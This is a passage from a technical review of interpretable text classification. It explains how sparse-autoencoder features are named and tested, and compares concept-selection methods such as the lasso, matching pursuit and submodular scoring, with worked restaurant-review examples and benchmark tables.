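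In one of the paper's experiments, GPT-4o wrote ten names for each of 20 features from Yelp reviews. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best name of each feature and 0.53 for the worst, which means many of the worst names scored lower than a name that fits everything would. On new reviews, the best names together explained 76 percent of the variation in star ratings, and the worst explained 61 percent. For one feature, the best name was about disputes over bills or refunds, while the worst was about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a problem and had almost no relation to the rating.

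Choosing among only three names makes less difference. On Congress, using one name per feature without scoring it produced 14 significant concepts instead of 15, and overall accuracy was the same.

### What a good name guarantees

HypotheSAEs selects features by how well they predict the label, but the reader sees only their names. The inequality from the second section limits how much the separation score (the gap in average label between texts with and without a property) can change when a name replaces its feature:

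|S(name) − S(feature)| ≤ δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[name doesn't fit], Pr[feature is inactive])

Suppose a feature is active on 90 of 1,000 reviews. Its name fits 80 reviews, 72 of which activate the feature. The name's precision is 72/80 = 0.9 and its recall is 72/90 = 0.8. The feature is inactive on 91 percent of the reviews and the name doesn't fit 92 percent, so δ = (1 − 0.8) / 0.91, or about 0.22.

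Suppose 500 of the 1,000 reviews are positive, including only 9 of the 90 that activate the feature. The average label is 0.10 for those 90 and 0.54 for the other 910, so the feature's separation score is 0.44. The inequality guarantees a score of at least 0.22 for the name, but the lowest possible score in this example is 0.31. That happens if the 72 shared reviews include all 9 positive reviews that activate the feature, and the 8 reviews that only the name fits are also positive.

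The proof compares the texts that activate the feature with the texts that fit the name. Labels lie between 0 and 1 and the two groups share most of their texts, so their average labels can differ by at most 1 − min(precision, recall), or 0.2 in the example. The averages for the texts outside each group can differ by at most 0.2 × (1 − p) / p, where p is the denominator of δ. The two limits add up to 0.2 / p. Ratings from one to five stars have a range four times as wide, so a δ of 0.22 allows a difference of 0.88 stars.

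However, a high F1 doesn't ensure a small δ. The inequality uses precision and recall over the whole collection, but the scoring test uses only 200 texts, all of which activate the feature at least weakly. A name may separate those texts well and still fit thousands of others on which the feature is inactive. HypotheSAEs therefore needs a further check, in which GPT-4o-mini applies the names to new texts and a regression tests whether the names predict the label.

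### Simpsons episodes and state highways

Movva and colleagues tested whether HypotheSAEs finds the right concepts by using data where those concepts were known in advance. They took Wikipedia articles that editors had sorted into detailed topics and gave a label of 1 to every article in the five most common topics. They then checked whether HypotheSAEs could recover the five topics from the labels, and repeated the test with congressional bills.

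The table compares the results with those of three other methods. BERTopic groups similar embeddings and names the groups. NLParam trains a small network to predict the label and names its internal units. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and, later, its errors. F1 here measures how well the named concepts match the planted topics. The hypotheses are 60 named concepts, 20 each for news headlines, Yelp reviews and congressional speeches. Time and cost are for the speeches only, with cost at January 2025 prices.

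| Method | F1, Wikipedia | F1, bills | Significant hypotheses | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.67 | 45 of 60 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.65 | 23 of 60 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.32 | 24 of 60 | 15 hours | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.25 | 20 of 60 | 10 hours | $11.02 |

On Wikipedia, HypotheSAEs produced concepts close to all five topics. It identified episodes of *The Simpsons* accurately, with an F1 of 0.92. For roads in the northeastern United States it produced "is about a New York State Route", which is too narrow, and for battles since 1800 it produced "is about a historical battle", which is too broad.

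A hypothesis counted as significant if it helped predict the label on new texts in a regression that also included the other 19. Duplicates are less likely to meet this test, but they can still do so when there are thousands of test texts. Six of the 15 significant concepts for Yelp are complaints about staff or service, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "mentions rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff". The 45 concepts therefore represent fewer than 45 separate ideas.

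Some of the Yelp concepts, such as plans to return to the restaurant, are also close to leaky. This was a bigger problem for HypoGeniC. It predicted the ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, but its strongest concepts included disappointment with the overall dining experience, which practically restates a low rating.

HypotheSAEs also found the concept of food poisoning, even though it is rare in reviews. Reviews that mention it have ratings 2.3 stars lower on average, but the concept explains only 2 percent of the variation in ratings.

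In the congressional speeches, the method found a pattern that a language model might not propose. One of the best signs of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", a routine request in Senate procedure. Republicans held the majority in that Congress, from 2005 to 2007, and the majority party manages the schedule, so the pattern is real but does not show a difference in political beliefs. BERTopic, which also starts from patterns in the data, found procedural requests too, but none of HypoGeniC's five significant concepts concerned procedure.

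HypotheSAEs is inexpensive because it runs the language model on few texts. Scoring three names for each of 20 features on 200 texts takes 12,000 answers from the model, while checking 20 concepts on all 114,000 training excerpts from the speeches would take 2.28 million. NLParam and HypoGeniC were slower and more expensive even though Movva and colleagues limited them to 20,000 excerpts.

### Ready-made dictionaries

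Training an autoencoder takes a lot of text. On the headlines, the features predicted the label less accurately than the original embeddings did (the AUC was 0.08 lower), and a larger dictionary didn't help. Movva and colleagues suspect that about 14,000 headlines were too few. A researcher with a small collection can instead use an autoencoder already trained on other texts.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire trained on the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.3 70B as it processed chatbot conversations. It has 65,536 features, of which 61,521 already had names. A program runs each document through Llama and records each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, which gives values for tens of thousands of concepts at once without asking a question about any of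 them.

Jiang and colleagues used these values to compare collections, find unexpected correlations, group texts and search them. In one test, they hid ten unusual texts, including Croatian texts full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The features revealed the planted combinations, while a language model that read the whole collection found them only when the texts were in certain orders. Methods that compared collections using only a language model cost two to eight times as much as using the features.

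Features of this kind can also describe how a text is written. When Jiang and colleagues searched for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, an ordinary embedding returned a text about loops, while the features returned a text that repeated the same words. But search worked best on texts similar to the conversations used to train the autoencoder. The existing names weren't always good enough, so the researchers renamed the 200 features that differed most before comparing the outputs of different chatbots.

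A large ready-made dictionary makes chance findings more likely. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, imagines an experiment that affects 100 of 10,000 features. Testing each feature at the usual 5 percent level would flag about 495 of the other 9,900 by chance. Even if the tests found all 100 real effects, 83 percent of the discoveries would be false.

Carlson's framework tests every feature but limits the chance of k or more false discoveries to 5 percent. With k = 1, the researcher can be fairly confident that there are no false discoveries. Setting k = 5 allows up to four false discoveries but finds more differences. In one experiment, some people read a news article about inflation, others read about tourism in Miami, and all of them later explained in their own words why prices had risen. The analysis covered 673 answers and 5,548 features. It found 3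 differences between the groups with k = 1 and 17 with k = 5, so at least 13 of the 17 are probably real.

HypotheSAEs would keep only the features that best predict which article a person had read. Carlson avoids such a filter because it can discard features that the experiment affected. In another inflation experiment, reading an explanation that blamed pent-up demand led people to use more words about greed. The original researchers' 16 hand-made categories had not revealed this effect.

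### Features for one classifier

Most features in a general dictionary are irrelevant to any particular classification task. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) presents ClassifSAE, which trains an autoencoder and a classifier together to gather the relevant features in one place. It explains a language model that already classifies texts, starting from the model's internal activations just before it gives its answer.

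The classifier is trained to reproduce the language model's label from only a small group of the features. Training therefore pushes information about the label into this group, while the other features help rebuild everything else. Le Bail and colleagues also found that some features repeated one another and were active on a very large share of the texts, so they penalized any feature that was active on more than a chosen share. For AG News, the resulting concepts included technology corporations and one that combined cybersecurity and spam.

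In a comparison with four other methods on seven language models and four datasets, ClassifSAE produced the most coherent concepts. However, removing one of its concepts changed the predictions less than removing one found by HI-Concept, a method designed to find influential concepts. One measure of coherence was the similarity between the embeddings of texts that activate the same feature. This measure favours concepts about subject over concepts about style, because two sarcastic reviews may have little else in common.

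Since the classifier learns from the language model's labels and not the correct ones, the features also reflect the model's mistakes. This makes them useful for finding out why the model behaves as it does, but less useful for learning what really distinguishes the classes.

### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders have done badly in some careful tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players. They trained classifiers on the internal activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B and on sparse autoencoder features computed from the same activations. For each task, they picked whichever classifier did best on validation data. A feature-based classifier did best on 14 tasks, but including feature-based classifiers among the options slightly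 lowered the average test score. Including them also brought no average benefit when training examples were scarce, when one answer was rare or when some labels were wrong.

Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern only known concepts, since the researcher in each task has already decided what to look for. The features are poorly suited to such tasks because they come from an imperfect reconstruction, which can't contain more information than the original activations. Steering a chatbot also starts from a chosen concept, and asking for that concept works better than raising a feature's activation. In HypotheSAEs, by contrast, the researcher doesn't yet know which concepts matter, and the autoencoder supplies a list to choose from. Errors also do less harm there, because an annotator can check a proposed concept directly in the texts.

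A concept bottleneck model has to find a vocabulary and then recognise its concepts in every new text. Peng and colleagues' argument is a reason to use the autoencoder for the first job and a language model for the second, as HypotheSAEs does when it tests its names. Much of the computation saved in finding the concepts is then needed when the model is in use, because the language model has to judge every concept for each new text. Using the autoencoder's activations as concept values takes less computation, but a feature can activate on texts that its name doesn't fit and fail to activate on texts that it does.

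The evidence for the distinction is still limited. HypotheSAEs is one of the two main successes that Peng and colleagues discuss, and the same five people wrote both papers. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried autoencoders on some problems involving unknown concepts, such as finding misleading patterns and errors in datasets. The features looked promising at first, but simpler methods achieved similar results. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction may be too strict, since newer methods have also improved results for known concepts.

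### Split features

The size of a dictionary affects which concepts it can contain. In an example from Movva and colleagues, a dictionary of 16 features has one for reviews that mention prices, while a dictionary of 32 might have separate features for high and low prices. This is called feature splitting, and it can leave a large dictionary with a feature for cheap cocktails at happy hour but none for price in general. For the headlines, Movva and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32 and 256 features and used the lasso to select features from both, which improved prediction on the validation texts.

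O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared feature dictionaries of different sizes on 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. They matched each feature in a larger dictionary to the feature in a smaller one with the most similar direction, and found that broad subjects split into narrower ones. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the embeddings more accurately, but each doubling in size reduced the error by only about 8 to 12 percent. Features in larger dictionaries were also harder to name, probably because fine distinctions are harder to describe.

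Splitting can also make an explanation repetitive. When Carlson studied how access to ChatGPT changed people's work emails, three of the ten largest effects concerned the same opening, "I hope this email finds you well". A related fault is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on some texts because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a feature named "mentions prices" might stay inactive on every review that complains about expensive wine. Explanations of those reviews would then leave out price, even though the feature's name looks right.

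### A different random start

Training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce different features. Suppose three reviews complain about food, service and price respectively, their embeddings are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the autoencoder has two features and no constant terms. Features for food and service rebuild two of the reviews exactly and leave an error of 1 on the third. The other two pairs of complaints do equally well, and no two features can do better. The random start may therefore determine which complaint the dictionary leaves out.

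Real dictionaries do share some features. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar features in separately trained autoencoders, and Carlson cites similar evidence from different kinds of language model. Carlson also argues that a researcher would find it hard to get a desired result by switching autoencoders. But a vocabulary of 20 concepts depends on 20 particular features, some of which may not recur. A developer can train several autoencoders and keep only the features that recur. A ready-made dictionary also keeps the features the same, but any concept it lacks will always be missing from the vocabulary.

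### Features without a good name

Some features predict the label but have no clear description. In Carlson's experiment with the news articles, none of the three differences found with k = 1 had a name that passed the test on held-out answers. GPT-4o and similar models will still write a name when asked. Claude described one of the three as responding to "a" or "an" before the word "result", which does not explain why people think prices rose.

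Movva and colleagues compare how accurately the 20 selected features and their names predict the outcome, which helps show how much poor names reduce accuracy. Using the names instead of the features didn't reduce accuracy on the congressional speeches. On Yelp, the share of the variation in ratings that the model explained fell by 6 percentage points. Poor names may partly explain that drop, but GPT-4o-mini may also have applied the names wrongly, and a yes or no can't express how strongly a feature is active.

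If a feature has no good name, the developer can leave it out and accept a less accurate model. Keeping it under a poor name preserves accuracy only if the predictor still uses the feature's activations, and the explanation then cites a concept that the prediction wasn't based on.

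## How is a small set chosen from a large pool?

For the congressional speeches, HypotheSAEs kept 20 of the 4,096 features in its dictionary. There are about 10⁵⁴ ways to make that choice. No program can try them all, so every selection method uses a shortcut.

The eight restaurant reviews from the second section show how the shortcuts differ. The task is to pick two concepts. Reviews 1 to 4 are positive. "Praises the food" and "calls the food tasty" are both true of reviews 1, 2 and 3, "mentions friendly staff" is true of 3 and 4, and "mentions the price" is true of 1, 2, 5 and 6. For now, the pool excludes the leaky concept "reviewer was satisfied".

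The simplest method ranks the concepts by separation score and takes the top two. These are the two food concepts, which both miss review 4. Ranking judges each concept on its own, so it doesn't penalize repetition.

### A price on every weight

The lasso chooses concepts and fits their weights at the same time. Movva and colleagues use this objective for numerical labels such as star ratings:

minimise (1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

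N is the number of texts, y holds their labels, Z holds the value of every candidate for every text, and βⱼ is the weight of candidate j. The first term is the average squared error. The second adds a penalty of λ for each unit of absolute weight. For yes-or-no labels, a logistic loss replaces the squared error.

Many weights end up at exactly zero, which removes their candidates. Raising a weight from zero to a tiny amount ε adds λε to the penalty and reduces the error by about (2/N)|zⱼ · r|ε, where zⱼ holds the candidate's values and r the current errors. If the reduction is smaller than the added penalty, the weight stays at zero.

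In the restaurant example, with a constant term and only one of the food concepts in the pool, food gets a weight when λ is below 0.375, friendly staff when it is below 0.231, and price when it is below 0.033. Movva and colleagues use binary search to find a penalty λ that leaves exactly H concepts. To get two concepts here, the search might start with λ = 0.4, which keeps none, and λ = 0.02, which keeps all three. The midpoint, 0.21, keeps food and staff, so the search stops.

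The penalty also shrinks the weights of the concepts it keeps. With a penalty of 0.21, the weights are 0.35 for food and 0.05 for staff, compared with 0.73 and 0.55 without a penalty, and the model still gets review 4 wrong. A developer should therefore use the lasso to pick the concepts, then refit their weights without the penalty.

If "calls the food tasty" is put back in the pool, only the sum of its weight and that of "praises the food" affects the predictions, because the two concepts have identical values. Putting a weight of 0.35 on either concept, or splitting it between them, gives the same error and the same penalty. The objective therefore has no unique solution, and the software's choice may depend on which concept comes first in the list. With near-duplicates there usually is a unique solution, but a single text can determine it. If one negative review called the food tasty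 without otherwise praising it, "praises the food" would get the weight first. If the same review praised the food without calling it tasty, "calls the food tasty" would get the weight first. This would hardly change the predictions, but every explanation would name "calls the food tasty" instead of "praises the food".

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) addresses some of this instability. It first puts all autoencoder features on the same scale, because features with small activations would otherwise need larger weights and so be penalized more. It then keeps the 16 to 256 features whose averages differ most between the two classes, fits a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, and ranks each feature by its median position across several fits. This favours features that are consistently important, but it may rank near-duplicates too low. If two near-duplicates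 alternate at the top, each can have a low median position even though every fit includes the idea they share.

The lasso can also select a concept that only reflects some other known difference between the texts. Suppose expensive restaurants get better ratings and their guests write more about wine. "Mentions the wine list" would then predict the rating even if wine made no difference among restaurants of the same price. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) keeps the three stages of HypotheSAEs but changes the selection to account for differences that the researcher names in advance.

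### What the chosen concepts leave unexplained

Greedy methods add one concept at a time. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which Pati and colleagues described in 1993, starts with an empty list. Each round, it adds the candidate that best matches the part of the label still unexplained (the residual), then refits all the weights to get a new residual.

In the restaurant example, the residual starts as each label minus the average, which is +0.5 for positive reviews and −0.5 for negative ones. The match between a candidate's values c and the residual r is |c · r| / ‖c‖. Food scores 1.5 / √3 = 0.87, staff 0.71 and price 0. After the program adds food, the model predicts 1 for reviews 1 to 3 and 0.2 for the others, which leaves a residual of 0 for the first three reviews, 0.8 for review 4 and −0.2 for the rest.

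| Candidate | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| praises the food | 0.87 | chosen |
| calls the food tasty | 0.87 | 0 |
| mentions friendly staff | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| mentions the price | 0 | 0.20 |

The duplicate's score falls to 0 because refitting removes from the residual everything the food concept could explain. The program therefore adds the "friendly staff" concept next.

*AnyBottle*, from October 2026, adapts this procedure to large dictionaries of autoencoder features. It requires an ordinary trained classifier, called the teacher, that runs on the same underlying language model. The concept model under construction is the student. Each round has four steps:

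1. The program fits the features chosen so far, plus a constant, to the teacher's outputs Y_T by least squares. The residual is R = Y_T − ĈŴ, where Ĉ holds the feature values and the constant, and Ŵ holds the fitted weights.
2. It takes the texts with the largest residuals and looks for blind spots, meaning words that influence the teacher's output but not the student's. Features that are active on these words become candidates. It drops those found in too few texts, ranks the rest by δ · log(1 + n), and keeps a shortlist. Here δ is a feature's average strength on the blind spots and n is the number of texts.
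3. It gives each feature on the shortlist the score ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖ over all the texts and adds the one with the highest score.
4. It retrains the student and decides whether to stop.

The logarithm in the second step gives a higher score to features that explain errors in many texts. A feature with an average strength of 2 in nine texts scores 2 × log 10 = 4.6, while one with an average strength of 5 in two texts scores 5 × log 3 = 5.5. If the second feature's strength were 4, it would score 4.4 and rank below the first.

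The loop ends under any of these conditions:

- No candidate survives the shortlist, or all of them score too low.
- The student's accuracy on validation texts is within a set distance of the teacher's.
- Neither the accuracy nor the share of the teacher's variance that the features explain has improved for a set number of rounds.
- The program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

It then goes back to the set with the highest validation accuracy and trains the final predictor on the true labels. During this training, it repeatedly hides all features after a random point in the selection order, so the predictor learns to work with only the first few concepts. The predictor can then use a short list for an easy text and a longer one for a hard text.

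The table shows the results on two text datasets, averaged over three runs. PubMed-20k contains sentences from medical abstracts, labelled by role, such as methods or results. The trained teacher is a small network trained on labelled texts. The prompted teacher is a language model that names the label without training on the task.

| Texts | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Selected concepts | Accuracy with them | All active features | Accuracy with them |
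|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | trained | 90.5 | 94 | 90.4 | 31,477 | 90.4 |
| AG News | prompted | 69.7 | 30 | 70.5 | 9,710 | 88.3 |
| PubMed-20k | trained | 76.1 | 100 | 76.0 | 25,893 | 73.6 |
| PubMed-20k | prompted | 27.9 | 23 | 43.8 | 7,853 | 70.9 |

With a trained teacher, about 100 concepts did as well as the whole dictionary or better. With the prompted teacher on PubMed-20k, the student was more accurate than its teacher, probably because the student's final weights come from the true labels. But it fell short of the 70.9 percent accuracy that the full dictionary made possible, because selection favored features that explain the teacher's outputs, and most of those outputs were wrong. A teacher that relies on an accidental pattern in the data causes a similar problem, since the selected concepts will reproduce that pattern.

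The scoring makes the list shorter. On six image datasets, the full method needed 145 concepts on average and was 0.4 points behind the teacher. When the program picked features at random, it needed 231 concepts and was 2.1 points behind.

### Diminishing returns

A second mention of tasty food is worth less than the first. A function f that scores sets of concepts is submodular if it always behaves this way. For any set A contained in a larger set B, and any concept v outside B,

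f(A ∪ {v}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {v}) − f(B)

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, built such a function for choosing concepts to classify images. Their method, LaBo, has GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, splits them into short concepts, and selects up to 50 per class. The score of a selection C from the pool S is

F(C) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max φ(s, c)

The first sum adds up the discriminability D(c) of each chosen concept c. The second adds up the similarity φ between each concept s in the pool and the chosen concept closest to it. Yang and colleagues call the second sum coverage. It measures how well the chosen names represent the other names in the pool, not how well they capture the information in the texts about the label. α and β set the balance between the two sums.

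Suppose the two food concepts have a similarity of 0.9, all other pairs have 0.3, and each concept has a similarity of 1 to itself. A list with only the friendly staff concept has a coverage of 1.9. Adding "calls the food tasty" raises it to 3.2. If the list also contains "praises the food", the same addition raises coverage only from 3.2 to 3.3.

To compute D, Yang and colleagues take a concept's average similarity to the images of each class, scale these averages to add up to 1, and calculate the negative entropy. If we use the share of reviews instead of image similarity, the food concepts and friendly staff get the maximum of 0 because they occur only in positive reviews, while price gets −1. A concept that holds for a single review in a thousand would also get 0, so being common doesn't raise a concept's D. With α and β both at 1, a greedy program picks a food concept, then friendly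 staff.

### The 63 percent guarantee

George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that a greedy choice of k concepts scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible score. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The function is submodular.
- The empty set scores 0, and adding a concept never lowers the score.
- The only restriction on the set is its size, k.
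- The program adds the concept with the largest gain in every round.

Adding all k concepts in the best set to the current list would close the gap between the list's score and the best score. Because returns diminish, at least one of those concepts would close at least 1/k of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k rounds, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best score, which is below 1/e. For two concepts, this bound is a quarter, so the greedy list is guaranteed at least 75 percent of the best score.

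Yang and colleagues say that adding a concept never lowers the score, but with the formula as written it can, because D is never positive. In the example, adding price to food and staff raises coverage by 0.7 and lowers discriminability by 1, so the total falls from 3.2 to 2.9. Adding a constant to every D so that none is negative fixes this. The change doesn't affect which set of k concepts is best, but the 63 percent guarantee then applies to the adjusted score. The guarantee also requires that none of the similarities be negative.

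The guarantee also applies only to the score F. A list with a high F may still predict badly, because accuracy isn't submodular. In the sarcasm example from the second section, sarcasm and words of praise were each useless alone but together determined the label, so adding the second concept improved accuracy more than adding the first. Ranking, the lasso with a linear predictor, and matching pursuit also miss this pair, since neither concept is related to the label until the other is in the model.

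Yang and colleagues tested the parts of their function on 11 image datasets. The figures are average accuracy in percent.

| How the program selects concepts | One labelled image per class | All training images |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| By similarity to the class | 54.6 | 84.9 |
| Coverage only | 59.7 | 85.6 |
| Discriminability only | 61.0 | 85.3 |
| Both | 63.0 | 85.7 |

With plenty of labelled images, selected concepts scored less than a point higher than randomly chosen ones, presumably because a set with 50 concepts per class could include many poor ones and still work well. Annotators also checked the ten images that the image model matched most closely to each concept. They agreed with only 14.1 percent of the matches for selected concepts, compared with 22.5 percent for randomly chosen ones. The selected concepts were more specific, and Yang and colleagues suggest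 that this made them harder for the image model to recognise.

The formula needs only embeddings, so a developer could apply it to text with a sentence embedding model like the one Sun and colleagues use. But the evidence from images may not apply to text, because the coverage term would treat opposites such as "fast service" and "slow service" as good substitutes for each other.

*Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) added a third term, the standard deviation of a concept's values over unlabelled images. This term removes concepts such as "may not become apparent for years", which no photograph of a skin lesion can show. With one labelled image per class, accuracy rose from 36.5 to 53.2 percent, but with two it rose by only 0.5 points, so the larger gain may be partly luck. In a collection of restaurant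 reviews, the term would remove "is a restaurant review", which is true of every text. It would also count against rare concepts such as "reports food poisoning", because a yes-or-no concept that holds for one text in a thousand has a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.5 for one that holds for half of them.

### The leaky concept comes first

"Reviewer was satisfied" is true of all four positive reviews and no others. The table shows what each method does when this concept is added to the pool. The result for LaBo's function is based on an assumed similarity of 0.6 between this general statement and every other concept.

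| Method | Choice without the leaky concept | Choice with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | both food concepts | the leaky concept, then food |
| Lasso | food and staff | only the leaky concept, at any penalty that keeps something |
| Matching pursuit | food, then staff | the leaky concept, after which nothing is left to explain |
| LaBo's function | food, then staff | the leaky concept, then food |

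Yang and colleagues delete class names from their concepts, but this doesn't catch "reviewer was satisfied", which reveals the label without using the word "positive". Someone has to read the pool and remove such concepts before the selection. Autoencoder features usually have no names at that stage, so the developer can check them only after naming them. The developer should then run the selection again, because deleting the leaky concept from the finished list isn't enough and, in the lasso's case, would leave an empty vocabulary.

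### Concepts that a classifier already uses

Matching pursuit looks only at how well a concept's values fit the target. Bhan and colleagues also consider whether the finished model will be able to detect the concept. Their method, CT-CBM, turns a trained text classifier into a concept bottleneck model, and it gives each candidate the score

score(c) = importance(c) × identifiability(c)

Importance and identifiability both use the concept's direction in the classifier's embedding space, which is the average embedding of texts with the concept minus the average embedding of texts without it. Importance measures how strongly the classifier's decisions depend on that direction, averaged over the training texts. Identifiability is the F1 score, measured against the annotations, of a rule that predicts a text has the concept if its embedding lies further along the direction than the median text's.

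The median is an odd threshold because it makes the program mark half of all texts as having the concept. F1 can reach 1 for a concept that holds for half of the texts, but for one that holds for 2 percent, even a perfect ordering of the texts gives a precision of 0.04 and an F1 of 0.08. The score therefore favours common concepts, regardless of how useful they are for prediction.

The program first chooses enough concepts that at least 99 percent of the training texts have one or more of them. To avoid repetition, it groups concepts that occur in the same texts and takes the highest-scoring ones from different groups. For the eight reviews, this rule would add "mentions the price" even after the food and staff concepts, because it is the only remaining concept that holds for any negative review. The program then adds more concepts, one per group, until the model performs nearly as well without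 the unnamed channel described in the second section as with it.

The table compares CT-CBM with the method of Tan and colleagues, which uses the whole pool. Both methods started from the same concepts and annotations, and the original classifier was BERT. Detection is the average F1 for recognising the concepts.

| Texts | BERT accuracy | Accuracy, whole pool | Accuracy, selected | Concepts, whole pool | Concepts, selected | Detection, whole pool | Detection, selected |
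|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 41 | 12 | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 63 | 18 | 79.5 | 92.9 |
| Legal contracts | 95.6 | 97.0 | 96.1 | 78 | 13 | 64.7 | 80.2 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 57 | 15 | 53.5 | 62.3 |
| Film genres | 91.7 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 68 | 14 | 68.7 | 84.5 |

Average detection is better partly because the selection leaves out concepts that are hard to detect. When Bhan and colleagues removed identifiability from the score, detection fell from 84.5 to 76.4 on film genres but only from 74.5 to 72.5 on AG News.

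### Ten examples per class

Every method described so far needs enough labelled texts to estimate weights or class averages. *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) classifies a text without a trained predictor, by its similarity to concepts that already belong to a class. An online summary of the paper describes two kinds of concept, each with its own test. Prototype concepts describe what the texts of one class share, while discriminative concepts describe what one class has and a particular other class lacks.

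A language model marks each labelled text as consistent with a concept (1), unrelated to it (0) or contradicting it (−1). A prototype concept stays if enough texts of its own class get a 1. A discriminative concept stays if texts of its own class get a 1 and texts of the contrasting class get a 0 or −1. On the eight reviews, "praises the food" would pass both tests for the positive class if three out of four counts as enough. "Mentions the price" would fail as a discriminative concept because it holds for two negative reviews. "Reviewer was satisfied" would pass both tests perfectly. Any number of duplicates of the food concept would pass as easily as the original, because each concept is tested separately.

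For a new text, the program first uses the prototype concepts to find the most likely classes, then uses the discriminative concepts to choose among them. It doesn't call a language model at this stage. The table shows accuracy in percent with ten labelled examples per class.

| Texts | Prototype concepts only | With discriminative concepts | Full method | Best other concept model | DeepSeek with the same number of examples |
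|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 75.1 | 80.3 | 83.9 | 63.3 | 96.3 |
| AG News | 72.2 | 79.3 | 85.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 |
| Medical abstracts | 55.3 | 55.5 | 60.7 | 37.8 | 63.7 |
| Financial queries | 60.5 | 64.9 | 77.4 | 50.6 | 83.6 |

Contrasting pairs of classes helped a lot on news but hardly at all on medical abstracts. The full method also rewrites concepts after errors and trains the embedding model further, so its lead over the other concept models doesn't come from selection alone. Four classes produce 12 contrasts and 150 produce 22,350, so the method compares only similar classes when there are many.

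### How many concepts?

Some methods let the developer choose the size of the set, while others use a stopping rule. A common approach is to plot validation accuracy against the number of concepts and look for the point where accuracy levels off. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, that point depended on the amount of labelled data.

| Concepts per class | Accuracy, one image per class | Accuracy, all images |
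|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| 5 | 52.5 | 83.8 |
| 10 | 58.0 | 84.7 |
| 25 | 61.7 | 85.3 |
| 50 | 63.0 | 85.7 |

With all the images, going from 10 to 50 concepts per class adds one point of accuracy but gives readers five times as many concepts. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which also studies images, argues that most work in the field reports only accuracy and ignores how much harder a large, repetitive list is to read. It proposes a measure that combines accuracy with the number of concepts. Any such measure has to set how many points of accuracy justify adding one more concept, and that depends on who will read the explanations.

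A sensible rule is to choose the smallest set whose validation accuracy is within the margin of error of the best set's. With 1,000 validation texts and an accuracy of 90 percent, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. Comparing two sets on the same texts is usually more precise than this figure suggests, but a rise of 0.2 points is still weak evidence for adding another concept.

Researchers who want to learn about the texts may prefer a longer list, even though a larger share of its concepts may fail. When Movva and colleagues asked for 20 concepts on the congressional speeches, 15 passed their test for real differences between the parties on new texts, compared with 33 when they asked for 100.

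### Separate texts for choosing and testing

Selecting features and testing them on the same texts can make chance patterns look real. Suppose none of 4,096 features is related to the label. A program tests each one, keeps the 20 with the strongest results, and tests those 20 again on the same texts. The usual correction for 20 tests, called the Bonferroni correction, lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. About ten of the 4,096 features will pass this threshold by chance (4,096 × 0.0025), and all of them will normally be among the 20. If the 20 were tested on new texts instead, the expected number of false findings would be 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05.

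Movva and colleagues therefore divide their data into three parts. For the speeches, they use 114,000 texts to train the autoencoder and select features, 16,000 to choose settings such as dictionary size, and 12,000 to test the named concepts at the 0.0025 threshold. They reserve a larger share of the headlines for testing, 4,400 of about 14,200, because a small test set can miss real effects. A developer can also correct for the whole pool, as Carlson recommends when a method generates thousands of candidates. For 4,096 features, the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.00001, which only strong effects would meet.

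Validation texts also become less reliable for measuring performance, because the stopping rule uses them in every round. On photographs of dog breeds, AnyBottle stopped when the student matched its teacher on the validation images, but the student was 1.8 points behind on the test images. On skin lesions, a stricter stopping rule added about 43 concepts. The gap to the teacher shrank by 5.7 points on the validation images but by only 0.4 on the test images, so most of the apparent improvement was specific to the validation images.

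With ten examples per class, almost no texts can be set aside, so the few-shot method uses the same texts to generate concepts, filter them and decide when to revise them. Revising the concepts after errors lowered accuracy on film reviews from 80.3 to 76.8 percent. Accuracy rose to 81.3 percent when each revised concept also had to be at least as similar as the original to the texts the original had matched correctly.

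## How do we know that a concept's name is clear and correct?

A concept can survive selection and still have a bad name. A restaurant vocabulary might contain these three:

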